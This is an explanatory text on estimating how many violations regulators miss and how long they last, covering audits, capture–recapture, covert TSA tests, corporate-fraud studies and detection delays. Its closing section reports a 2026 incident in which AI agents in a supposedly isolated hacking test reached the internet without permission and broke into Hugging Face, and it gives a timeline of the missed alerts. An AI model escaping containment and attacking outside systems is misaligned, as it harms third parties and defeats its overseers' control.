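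Any evaluator can copy a check in the same paper, which compares an estimate of total violations from random inspections with what targeted enforcement finds. The estimate should not be lower, because the targeted findings are a minimum for the total. Among the top 0.01% of earners by reported income, ordinary audits reached 17% of taxpayers a year and found unpaid tax equal to 1.2% of what the whole group owed. The estimate from random audits was less than 0.05%. Sampling error might explain the gap if the ordinary audits caught all of the group's evasion, but not if they caught only half.

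Including more rich taxpayers in the sample would not have solved the problem, because auditors usually did not examine the businesses that earned them much of their income. When the IRS audited a small random sample of S corporations, private companies whose profits are taxed as their owners' income, it found that these companies under-reported about 20% of their net income, five times as much as audits of individuals had found for broadly similar business income. Guyton and colleagues stress that the weakness lay in the audit procedures used from 2006 to 2013 and is not inherent in random audits.

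### Repeated inspection

When two inspectors check the same sites independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many violations both missed. The method is called capture–recapture, after the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing a first catch, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second.

Suppose inspector A finds 20 violations at a group of sites, inspector B finds 30 at the same sites, and 12 of them are the same. B found 12 of A's 20, or 60%. If B was equally good at finding the violations that A missed, then B's 30 are 60% of the total, which must be 50. The formula is

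total = (A's findings × B's findings) ÷ findings in common = (20 × 30) ÷ 12 = 50.

Together the inspectors found 20 + 30 − 12 = 38 different violations, so they both missed an estimated 12. The calculation also gives each inspector's sensitivity, which is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%, for A and 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, for B. An agency can estimate q for its random inspections by sending a second inspector to some of the same firms.

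The estimate depends heavily on the overlap, which is often small. If the inspectors had nine findings in common instead of 12, the estimated total would be 67, and with 15 it would be 40. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 36 to 64, but the inspectors have already found 38 violations, so the total can't be lower than 38.

The method works only if B does not see A's notes and the firm does not repair or hide anything between visits. The inspectors must also describe what they find precisely enough for an analyst to match their records. If A writes "defective valve" and B writes "leak in the east hall" about the same fault, the analyst may count two violations, which lowers the overlap and makes the estimated total too high.

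The most common failure is that both inspectors find the same easy cases. For example, 50 of 100 violations might be obvious and the other 50 well hidden. Each inspector has an 80% chance of finding each obvious violation and a 20% chance of finding each hidden one. The average results are as follows.

| | Obvious | Hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
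| Found by B | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Missed by both | 2 | 32 | 34 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74 violations. The inspectors have found 66, so they would conclude that they missed eight, when they actually missed 34. Their findings overlap mostly because the obvious cases are easy for everyone to find, and this makes the inspectors look more thorough than they are. If half of the violations were impossible for inspectors of this kind to find, the estimate would omit that half, however many of these inspectors the agency sent.

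Analysing obvious and hidden violations separately would remove the error in this example, but that requires knowing which type each violation is, including those nobody found. A more practical remedy is to choose a second inspector who works differently from the first. The IRS's 1976 check did this, in effect, by using bank and employer documents. These couldn't reveal cash income, which auditors were probably bad at finding too, but what they did reveal didn't depend on the auditors' habits or fatigue.

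Going too far in that direction produces the opposite error. If A looks mainly at water pipes and B mainly at chimneys, they will have few findings in common even if each misses very little in their own field, and the estimated total will be far too high. In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and examiners from the random audit programme separately reviewed returns with income above $30 million to decide which issues to examine. GAO reported that, in early results, the two groups generally picked out different issues. These results suggest that ordinary examiners overlook some issues, but they would be a poor basis for the formula. The reviews also identified possible problems rather than proven ones.

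A second inspection costs about as much as the first, but an agency can limit the expense by repeating only a random sample of visits. The law or the agency's own rules may be a greater obstacle. IRS officials told GAO that they could not test their adjustment in the field because they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice.

### Planted tests

In a planted test, the evaluator knows the right answer in advance. Someone places a number of violations where inspectors ought to find them, without telling the inspectors, and counts how many they report. The sensitivity is

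q = planted violations found ÷ planted violations.

If inspectors find 30 of 50, q is 0.6, as in the example of the 1,000 firms. This value has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the estimate of 200 violators could range from about 163 to 259, even before allowing for chance in the sample of firms.

The best-known programme of this kind tests airport screening in the United States. According to HSToday, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regularly tries to sneak guns and simulated bombs past its own screeners, at checkpoints or in checked baggage. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, runs separate tests. In 2015 ABC News reported that testers posing as passengers had carried potential weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off the alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed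 the fake explosive taped to his back.

Three detections in 70 tests give a q of about 4%. If the 70 tests were a fair sample of the threats screeners face, the true value would be between about 1% and 12%, so even a test this small can show that detection was very poor. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the agency's internal tests had similar results, which makes bad luck or unusually skilful testers a less likely explanation.

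In September 2015 the inspector general discussed the results of covert tests at eight airports. The Washington Times (2015) reported that investigators traced the failures to technology, human error and TSA procedures. Planted tests have an advantage over the other two methods in identifying such causes, because the tester knows where the object was and what each screener did, and can tell whether the scanner failed to show it or a person ignored the image.

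In 2017 the inspector general's testers carried mock knives, guns and explosives. Fortune (2017) reports that a source told ABC News the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80%. It is unclear whether q had really risen from 4% to about 20%, because the number of tests is not public, and neither are the details of what the testers carried and how they hid it. If the objects in 2017 were easier to spot, the screeners may not have improved. An agency that wants to follow q over time has to keep some of its planted cases equally difficult from one round to the next.

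Planted violations can be easier to find than real ones. Their designers can only plant what they have thought of, whereas a smuggler may have spent months looking for a weakness. Inspectors may learn that a test is under way and pay more attention. Testers may also lack an offender's skill. Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* cites a source who said that the testers in 2017 were secretaries and administrative workers rather than security experts. If so, trained attackers might have done even better.

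Planted violations can also be harder to find than real ones. A government tester may know the screening procedures and hide an item where they are weakest, while a passenger who has forgotten a pocket knife makes no effort to hide it. Real violations also leave traces that planted ones lack. A factory that dumps waste every night has neighbours who complain and employees who talk, and a terrorist plot may come to the attention of the police long before anyone reaches the airport. So a q of 4% at the checkpoint doesn't mean that 96% of real attacks would succeed.

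An evaluator can reduce these differences by modeling planted cases on real violations that came to light by accident, for example through a whistleblower or a breakdown. Violations that inspectors found themselves are a worse model, because inspectors can already detect that kind. Testers should also report results separately for easy and difficult cases, since an average depends on how many of each they planted.

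Estimating the total number of real violations requires both q and the number that inspectors found. If screeners found 60 real knives in a month and q was 0.3 in planted tests, about 200 real knives reached the checkpoint and about 140 got through. This works only if the planted knives were about as hard to find as the real ones.

Each test is fairly cheap, but it needs secrecy, legal protection for the testers and a planted object that is harmless if nobody finds it. Some violations are impractical to plant: a tester can slip a false invoice into a set of accounts, but can't make a refinery leak. Secrecy also means that outsiders can seldom check the results. GAO's *Aviation Security*, the public version of a classified study from 2019, omits the results of the TSA's tests.

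Secrecy can keep test results from the people who need them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in 2026 that an inspector general's audit, which included new covert tests, had raised serious concerns about airport screening. The Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. Nearly five months after the audit, the TSA had not submitted the formal response that was due within 90 days. The tests may have measured q well, but q won't improve until someone acts on the result.

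### Choosing a method

The number of firms matters most when it is small. If perfect inspectors find no violations at 30 of an industry's 40 firms, at most two violators are plausible among the ten left unchecked. It may be simpler to inspect all 40, which removes sampling error. The agency can then use the money it would have spent on a larger sample for second visits that measure q.

Rare violations are much harder to estimate. If five of 1,000 firms violate and an inspection detects a violation 60% of the time (q = 0.6), inspecting a random sample of 100 firms will find nothing about 73% of the time. Sampling high-risk groups more heavily helps, provided every firm keeps some chance of selection and the analyst weights the results. If that still requires more inspections than the agency can carry out, planted tests can at least show whether inspectors would recognise a violation if they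 saw one.

| Situation | Best starting point | Main weakness to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Many firms, common violations, power to inspect any of them | A few hundred random inspections, with second visits to some of the firms | A single q applied to easy and hidden violations alike |
| Many firms, rare violations | Random inspections weighted towards high-risk groups, plus planted tests | False reports, which can outnumber real violations |
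| Few firms, each with many possible violations | Inspection of every firm by two independent teams | Both teams finding the same easy cases |
| A steady flow of items to check, such as bags, invoices or forms | Planted tests mixed into the flow | Planted cases that do not resemble real ones |
| Second visits forbidden or impractical | Comparison of inspectors' findings with outside records | Violations that leave no outside record |

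The choice of method often depends on access. Random inspection requires a complete list of firms and the power to enter any of them, which usually only the regulator has. An outside auditor can more easily repeat part of the regulator's work if the regulator keeps good files, although rereading a file can't reveal what the first inspector never wrote down. Planted tests need the cooperation of someone senior in the organisation being tested, and everyone else who knows about them must keep them secret.

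## Estimating missed violations from existing enforcement data

Random inspections, second inspections and planted tests all need an evaluator who can decide where inspectors look. Often nobody can, or the violations happened years ago and only the enforcement records remain. Those records give the number of detected violations, D, which is the detection rate, p, times the total number of violations, V. To estimate p and V separately, an evaluator needs more information, such as a sudden change in how hard people looked for violations, or a measurement that doesn't depend on the regulator.

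### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. One of them was Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke that autumn. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice, the firm collapsed, and its clients had to find new auditors. These auditors had good reason to expose old misstatements before becoming responsible for them. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched Andersen's former clients for other scandals.

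Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this sudden scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected. They made two assumptions. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies. After it, the scrutiny exposed every fraud at those clients. The share of former Andersen clients caught is then the true fraud rate, and

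detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught.

The sample contained 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Managers could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny when they started these frauds, so the scrutiny exposed frauds it had not deterred.

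For securities fraud that auditors exposed, the published figures imply seven cases among the former Andersen clients (1.98%) and 14 among the others (0.58%). Dividing 0.58 by 1.98 gives a detection rate of 0.29. The study repeated the calculation for three other measures of misconduct.

| Measure | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 0.29 |
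| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud of all kinds, from shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 0.47 |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC | 59 | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues prefer a rate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which combines the first two measures. The assumption of complete exposure is most plausible for misstated accounts, which new auditors were well placed to find. It is less plausible for the shareholder lawsuits, some of which concern secrets other than misstated accounts. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for failing to disclose that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with Christie's, which a new auditor could easily have missed.

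In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by the estimated detection rate of 0.33 gives the study's main result, that about 10% were committing securities fraud, whether or not it was detected, with an interval of 7% to 14%. The detected cases are alleged frauds that companies settled for at least $3 million, without a court ruling on whether anyone intended to deceive. The same calculation for corrected accounts gives 41%, but many of those misstatements may have been minor.

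The 10% estimate assumes that securities fraud in general is as hard to detect as misstated accounts. With the lawsuits' own detection rate of 0.47, the estimate falls to about 7%.

### Why the fraud estimate is a lower bound

The new scrutiny probably missed some frauds, since about a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. If so, the true detection rate is lower than the ratio. For example, if the scrutiny exposed 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the normal detection rate would be 0.8 × 0.33, or about 0.26, and nearly 13% of large companies would have been committing fraud.

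Other companies probably also received more scrutiny than usual after Enron, which would have raised the share of them caught and made the normal detection rate look higher than it was. Both problems lead to an underestimate of fraud, so Dyck and colleagues call their figure a lower bound.

The bound still depends on the first assumption. If Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies, the method would underestimate detection and overestimate fraud. The study compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were significantly worse. Misstated accounts were somewhat more common among Andersen's clients, at 16.4% against 13.7%. If that difference were real, the detection rate for this measure would rise from 0.34 to about 0.40. But some of the difference may result from the later scrutiny, because a misstatement from 1999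 enters the data only once somebody finds it.

A second check covered frauds that came to light from 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded. The two groups no longer differed significantly, which is evidence against a lasting difference in honesty. The result also suggests that the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only led to earlier discovery, more frauds should have come to light at the other companies than at the scrutinized ones in those years.

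However, the estimate based on auditors' discoveries depends heavily on which cases are included. It would have been 0.41 instead of 0.29 with two fewer cases among Andersen's former clients, and it rises to 0.59 without communications and transport companies. The estimate from corrected accounts stays between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region the study leaves out, so it better supports a rate of about one third.

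The estimate of fraud fell as the study developed. In a draft with the same title, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) relied on auditors' discoveries alone and put the detection rate at 0.267. They divided a higher figure for known fraud, 4.0%, by this rate to estimate that 15% of large companies, or about one in seven, committed fraud. The 4.0% included an allowance for cases that had not yet surfaced. The draft's other measures of accounting fraud implied only 7% to 9%. *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* (2021) put the detection rate at one third and the estimate of fraud at 11%.

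The 2014 draft also estimated the detection rate without relying on Andersen. It used a statistical model to predict how often fraud would come to light if six conditions that favour detection held at once, including wide coverage by analysts and financial rewards for employees who report fraud. The prediction was 8.44%, compared with 1.84% otherwise, which gives a detection rate of 0.22. Managers who face that much scrutiny probably commit less fraud, so the true detection rate is likely to be lower.

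### Who finds corporate fraud first

The rate of one third covers detection by anyone, not just by the SEC. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the alleged fraud to light. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press usually called the whistleblower.

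Employees were the first to uncover the fraud in 17% of cases, the media in 13%, and regulators outside the financial markets in another 13%. Auditors accounted for 10%, the SEC for 7%, and shareholders and law firms for about 3% each. If a third of all frauds are detected, and the SEC is first to uncover 7% of those, it is first to uncover only about 2% of the total. This figure is rough because the two studies define fraud differently. It also understates the SEC's contribution, since the agency investigates many cases that others reveal.

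The share of frauds revealed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, and the SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%. Financial rewards also seem to encourage people to report fraud. Under a federal law on fraud against the government, people who provide evidence can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such cases are common in health care, where employees revealed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But of the employees who came forward and whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

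A regulator can therefore raise the detection rate without more inspections by rewarding or protecting people who already know about a violation. But these shares cover only the frauds that were detected, so we can't tell from them who would have been best placed to find the rest.

### Separating violation from detection statistically

Most industries never have a scandal like Andersen's that researchers can use to estimate missed violations. The alternative is the kind of model that the IRS uses to estimate what its examiners miss. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein 1990) presents it as a general method. The first of its two equations predicts v, the probability that a firm violates, from characteristics such as the firm's size or industry. The second predicts p, the probability that the agency detects a violation if there is one, from characteristics such as the inspector's experience.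 The agency's records show only whether it detected a violation, so they don't distinguish firms that complied from firms whose violations it missed.

| What happened | What the record shows | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The firm violated and the agency found it | Violation | v × p |
| The firm violated and the agency missed it | No violation | v × (1 − p) |
| The firm complied | No violation | 1 − v |

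The probability of a clean record is the sum of the last two rows, 1 − vp. If every firm had the same v and p, the probability of a particular set of records with D violations among N firms would be

(vp)^D × (1 − vp)^(N − D).

The computer looks for the values of v, the share of firms that violate, and p, the chance that the agency detects a violation, that make the likelihood as large as possible. If the agency recorded violations at 60 of 1,000 firms, the likelihood is largest when vp is 0.06. But v could be 10% and p 60%, or v 30% and p 20%. Both pairs fit the records equally well, and data on more firms of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

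The method needs a factor that affects whether inspectors detect violations but not whether firms commit them. Suppose an agency assigns its inspectors by rota, so that an inspector's experience is unrelated to how a firm behaves. New inspectors record violations at 5.0% of firms, those with five years' experience at 7.3%, and those with ten years' at 8.8%. The differences must come from detection, so new inspectors find little more than half as many violations as the most experienced ones. The rates don't show how many violations the most experienced inspectors miss.

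The estimate also requires an assumption about the shape of the detection curve. A common one is that each additional five years of experience multiplies the odds of detection by the same factor. If 10% of firms violate, the three groups detect 50%, 73% and 88% of violations. The odds are then 1, 2.7 and 7.3, rising by a factor of about 2.7 each time. If 20% of firms violate, the groups detect 25%, 36.5% and 44%, and the odds rise by a factor of 1.7 and then 1.4. Of the two rates, 10% fits the assumption, so it becomes the estimate. But if each additional five years actually multiplies the odds by a smaller factor than the last, 20% may be correct, and no one could detect the mistake from the records.

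Cohen (2007), in *Gains, Claims and Pains*, a thesis on workplace safety, works out when such models have a unique answer. As a rule of thumb, at least one equation needs a suitably curved shape and a variable that takes three or more values and does not affect the other equation. Cohen also gives examples of failure:

- **The same variables in both equations.** If firm size is the only variable and both equations have the same shape, they can trade places. A result in which 80% of large firms violate and the agency detects 20% of the violations fits as well as one in which 20% violate and the agency detects 80%.
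- **Exponential curves.** Multiplying v by a constant and dividing p by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged, so the model can't determine the level of either.
- **Too few values.** If the separating variable takes only two values, such as "new" and "experienced", many different curves pass through both points.

A support page for the statistical software Stata also warns about using the same variables in both equations of a *bivariate probit with partial observability*, a standard version of this model, because the model may then have no unique answer. A program may still print an estimate. An analyst can check for this problem by seeing whether very different values of v and p give almost the same likelihood.

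When inspectors can record several violations per inspection, the average number recorded is the average number present times the chance of detecting each one, which is still a product of two unknowns. The estimate also depends on which inspections are included. Cohen used only planned inspections of American paper manufacturers, leaving out visits that followed an accident or complaint because those firms were already under suspicion.

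### An application to clean air enforcement

Konisky and Reenock (2013), in *Compliance Bias and Environmental (In)Justice*, applied the method to the US Clean Air Act to examine whether regulators miss more violations in poor and minority neighbourhoods. They used 153,580 yearly records of industrial facilities from 2001 to 2004, and counted a violation if regulators had classed the facility as a high-priority violator at any point in the year.

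The main variable that separated the two equations was who in the state agency could sign enforcement actions. In South Carolina this was a civil servant five levels below the agency's head, while in Tennessee it was usually the head. Konisky and Reenock argued that senior managers want their agency to report high compliance, and so have more reason to overlook violations where residents are unlikely to protest. They assumed that factory managers don't know who signs and wouldn't change their behaviour if they did.

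Facilities in areas with a larger Hispanic population were more likely to commit violations, and regulators were less likely to detect them. The same was true of poorer areas, but not of areas with a larger African American population. An analysis of recorded violations alone would have understated the differences in violation rates, because regulators missed some of the additional violations.

Konisky and Reenock estimated how many more violators would go undetected if the Hispanic share of the population rose by 10% around 6,913 facilities. The increase would be about 150 where residents had no organised environmental groups, but about 50 where such groups were strong. It would be nearly 140 where senior managers signed enforcement actions and 80 where field officers did. The study gives no overall detection rate.

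The results call for caution because several variables have nearly equal and opposite coefficients in the violation and detection equations. The coefficient for the Hispanic share is 0.0069 in the first and −0.0069 in the second, and social class, unemployment and the governor's party show a similar pattern. Real bias could produce this, but so could a model that has trouble separating its equations, because more violation and less detection cancel out in the records. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumption about signatures. If companies learn that headquarters is lenient and pollute more as a result, the model will attribute some of their behaviour to the regulator.

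### Price-fixing cartels

Companies that fix prices keep their agreements secret, so no authority has a full list of cartels to sample from. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, used data on American cartels that the authorities had caught to estimate that a cartel's chance of getting caught in a given year was at most 13% to 17%.

If cartels face the same risk of being caught every year, and those that are caught survive for 6.5 years on average, the yearly risk is roughly 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%. The share of all cartels that authorities catch is a different figure because it also depends on how long the uncaught cartels last. At 15% a year, authorities would catch 28% of cartels that planned to run for two years and 56% of those that planned to run for five.

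The estimate is a maximum because only caught cartels enter the data. Suppose half of all cartels face a 15% yearly risk of being caught and the other half hide too well to ever be found. An estimate based on the records would be 15%, because they cover only the first half, but the average risk when the cartels form is 7.5%. Recorded durations also have their own biases.

Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, used data on companies that the authorities had caught more than once. Under the capture–recapture method, if few of the companies caught in one period are caught again in another, many more probably remain uncaught. Applied to European cases, the method suggested that authorities discovered less than a fifth of the companies that took part in cartels. This method too uses only caught companies, but its error can go in either direction. The estimated detection rate will be too low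 if companies stop fixing prices after a first fine or learn to hide it better, because there will be fewer repeat cases. It will be too high if some companies are careless and get caught repeatedly.

### Independent measurements and anonymous surveys

For pollution, an evaluator can compare what plants or their auditors report with independent measurements. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had independent teams take readings and found that 59% exceeded the limit. On these figures, the auditors had reported at most 12% of the violators.

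Such a comparison is convincing because it needs no model of how firms behave. But a reading covers one place and time, so it can miss a plant that pollutes only at night. The estimated detection rate is then too high. If the law excuses some high readings, such as those during start-up, the estimate is too low.

Financial records sometimes allow a similar check. A share option is worth more to an executive if its official date falls when the share price was low, and some companies chose the date afterwards. Anyone can check for this by comparing the declared dates with past share prices. Dyck and colleagues report that Bebchuk and colleagues did this for 1996 to 2005 and estimated that 12% of listed companies had chief executives or directors whose option dates were suspiciously favourable. Few people knew of the practice before 2005, so companies had little reason to disguise it.

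Surveys ask the violators themselves. People may not admit to an offence even on an anonymous form, so some surveys use chance to protect them. Suppose each athlete privately uses a random device that selects a question about doping two times in three, and otherwise a harmless question to which half of people would answer yes. Nobody else knows which question the athlete answered. If a share d has doped, the expected share of yes answers is

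(2/3 × d) + (1/3 × 1/2).

If 40% answer yes, d is 35%, although no individual answer reveals anything.

In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) used a design of this kind to survey 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011. They estimated that 44% of athletes at the athletics world championships and 57% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. Blood and urine tests at the events were positive in 0.5% and 3.6% of cases, respectively. Comparing the survey estimates directly with these rates would exaggerate how much the tests missed, because an athlete who doped months earlier may have nothing left to detect. Even so, the gap is far too large to treat few positive tests as evidence of little doping.

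Athletes who deny doping despite the protection make the survey estimate too low, while those who rush through the instructions and press "yes" can make it too high. A survey's wording also affects what it measures. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey of 169 finance chiefs which found that 18% of public companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. This isn't a rate of fraud, because some ways of managing earnings stay within accounting rules.

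### What each method assumes

| Method | Main assumption | Effect on the estimated detection rate if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden scrutiny of one group | The scrutiny exposes everything | Too high |
| | The group was no more dishonest than others beforehand | Too low if it was more dishonest |
| Two equations for violation and detection | A known factor affects only one of them, and the curves have the right shape | Too high or too low |
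| Duration of caught cartels | Cartels that escape face the same yearly risk | Too high |
| Companies caught more than once | A first case does not change a company's behaviour or its chance of getting caught | Too low if companies reform or hide better |
| | All companies are equally easy to catch | Too high |
| Independent measurement | The instrument registers every violation | Too high |
| | The instrument registers nothing lawful | Too low |
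| Anonymous survey | Violators admit what they did | Too high |
| | Respondents read the question carefully | Too low if careless answers add false admissions |

Comparing estimates from several methods helps only if the methods measure the same thing. Dyck and colleagues list other estimates of corporate misconduct that mostly fall between 10% and 18%, close to their own. But these estimates cover different kinds of misconduct, including backdated options, managed earnings and fraud at newly listed companies, so the agreement is partly a coincidence. One model in the same list, which uses a broader definition of manipulation, implies that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of the manipulation is detected. An evaluator who has only enforcement records should therefore first define a violation, then choose two methods that are likely to err in opposite directions,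 so that the true rate probably lies between the two results.

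## Measuring how long violations last before they are found

To measure detection delay, an evaluator needs to know when each violation began and when somebody noticed it. Several dates could count as the end of the delay, and the choice often determines whether a firm or regulator looks fast or slow.

### Separate clocks for the firm and the regulator

Suppose a filter at a paint factory breaks on 1 March and solvent vapour starts to escape. From 11 March, a gauge in the control room shows an unusual pressure. On 20 April the manager works out that the filter has failed. The factory reports the leak to the environmental agency on 5 May and replaces the filter on 15 May. The agency imposes a fine on 1 December.

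| Interval | Days | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Start to first available sign | 10 | The factory's instruments |
| First sign to recognition by the firm | 40 | The factory's attention to its own data |
| Recognition to notice to the regulator | 15 | The factory's candour, and the legal deadline if there is one |
| Recognition to containment | 25 | The factory's ability to stop the leak |
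| Start to notice to the regulator | 65 | The regulator's detection delay |
| Notice to formal action | 210 | The agency's investigators and lawyers |
| Start to containment | 75 | How long the violation lasted, whoever was to blame |

The first four intervals measure the firm's performance, while the 210 days from notice to fine measure the agency's. The leak had ended 200 days before the agency imposed the fine, so a faster fine would not have helped the neighbours, though it might have deterred other factories sooner.

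Responsibility for the 65 days is less clear. When an agency relies on firms to report their own leaks, any delay by the firm means the agency finds out later. The agency would share the blame if an inspector had visited on 1 April and overlooked the broken filter, and the legislature would share it if the agency had no power to inspect.

Legal deadlines can also affect how firms behave. If a firm must report within 15 days of recognising a violation, it has a reason to delay recognising it. A deadline that runs from the first available sign gives the firm a reason to install fewer gauges. Measuring from the start of the violation avoids both problems, but the start is usually the hardest date to establish. When an inspector finds a broken filter, the only evidence of when it broke is often that the previous inspector thought it was working, and that inspector may have missed the fault. An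 evaluator should therefore give the earliest and latest plausible start instead of a single date.

### The expected delay under regular inspections

If a violation continues until an inspector finds it, an evaluator can predict its average duration from the time between inspections, T, and the probability that an inspection will detect it, q.

A violation can begin at any moment between two visits, so the next visit is on average half an interval away, or T/2. The inspector may then miss it. If each visit succeeds with probability q, it takes 1/q visits on average to find the violation, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. Each visit after the first adds a full interval T, and there are on average 1/q − 1 of these. So

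expected delay = T/2 + T × (1/q − 1) = T × (1/q − 1/2).

An agency might have to choose between one thorough inspection a year that finds half of the violations present and four short ones that each find 30%.

| | Annual, q = 0.5 | Quarterly, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first inspection | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| Average time added by inspections that miss the violation | 12 months | 7 months |
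| Expected delay | 18 months | 8.5 months |
| Chance of finding the violation within a year of its start | 50% | 76% |
| Chance that it is still undetected after three years | 12.5% | 1.4% |

The short inspections halve the delay even though each one is less likely to find the violation. The plating workshop saves $500 a month, so a $5,000 fine would exceed its average savings under quarterly inspections ($4,250) but not under annual ones ($9,000).

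If the agency can double q, this always shortens the delay more than doubling the number of visits does. With annual inspections and a q of 0.5, the delay is 18 months. Doubling the number of visits would cut it to nine months, and doubling q to 1, so that inspections miss nothing, would cut it to six.

The formula assumes that every visit has the same chance of finding a violation, regardless of earlier visits. That is often wrong, because a discharge pipe that one inspector overlooked is probably hard for the next one to see. Suppose half of all violations are obvious, with a q of 0.9, and half are well hidden, with a q of 0.1. The average q is still 0.5, but under annual inspections the expected delay is about seven months for the obvious violations and nine and a half years for the hidden ones. The overall average is therefore about five years, compared with 18 months if every violation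 had a q of 0.5.

The same problem affects automatic monitoring. A sensor that checks for a fault every hour, with only a 1% chance of detecting it each time, would take about four days on average to find it if the checks were independent. If the sensor can't register that kind of fault at all, checking more often won't help.

Regular visits also let firms prepare. An agency can prevent this by visiting on a random day each year, which raises the expected delay only from 18 months to about 18.5. If it sent inspectors at completely random times, averaging one visit a year, the expected delay would be two years, because some firms would by chance go a long time without a visit.

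### Two biases in published averages

An agency can calculate a delay only for the violations it found, which can be a misleading sample. Suppose every violation lasts one month and then ends on its own. An annual inspection falls within that month one time in 12, and with a q of 0.5 it finds the violation half the time, so the agency finds about 4% of violations. It finds them two weeks after they began, on average, so it could truthfully report an average detection delay of two weeks while missing about 96% of violations.

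When violations don't end by themselves, data on detected violations leave out the slowest cases. Suppose 80 violations begin under annual inspections, each with a 50% chance of finding a given violation (q = 0.5). After three years, inspectors will typically have found 40 after an average of six months, another 20 after an average of 18 months and another 10 after an average of 30 months. The other ten are still undetected. The average delay for the 70 known cases is about 13 months, but the expected delay for all 80 is 18 months.

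The other bias arises because a long violation is more likely to be in progress when an inspector arrives. Suppose that 120 month-long violations and ten year-long ones begin each year. On any given day about ten of each kind are under way, so an inspector who checked every firm that day and missed nothing would find equal numbers, although only 8% of all violations are long. Without intervention, the violations found that day would last 6.5 months on average, compared with 1.8 months for all violations. If the evaluator can establish how long each would have lasted, they can correct the average by giving a year-long violation one twelfth the weight of a month-long one.

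The missing cases can make an agency look faster at finding violations than it is, and the surplus of long violations can make violations seem to last longer than they do. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

### How a regulator can look slower while it improves

Suppose 20 violations begin each year. In the first year an agency finds 10 of them, each after four months. In the second year it buys better instruments and finds 12 of the new violations, each after three months. The instruments also reveal six violations that had gone unnoticed for three years.

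| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New violations found | 10, after 4 months each | 12, after 3 months each |
| Old violations found | 0 | 6, after 36 months each |
| Average delay | 4 months | 14 months |
| Median delay | 4 months | 3 months |
| Share of new violations found within six months | 50% | 60% |

The average delay more than triples, although the agency finds more of the new violations and finds them sooner. If it ignored the six old cases, its average would fall to three months. Judging an agency by its average delay therefore gives it a reason to ignore old violations.

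The median, the delay of the middle case, gives the right answer here, but it would jump to 36 months if old cases made up more than half the findings. The share of a year's new violations found within six months of starting is more reliable because old cases can't affect it. To calculate it, the agency has to wait until six months after the year ends and estimate how many violations began that year in all, for example from random inspections. An agency without such an estimate can at least report old and new cases separately.

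### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The timing of a security incident in the summer of 2026 is documented in unusual detail. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its AI models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report, so they are largely the company's own account of its delays.

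| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test and let the run continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | A second alert led staff to open a security incident and take a compromised internal system offline | OpenAI's incident responders |
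| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, by 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
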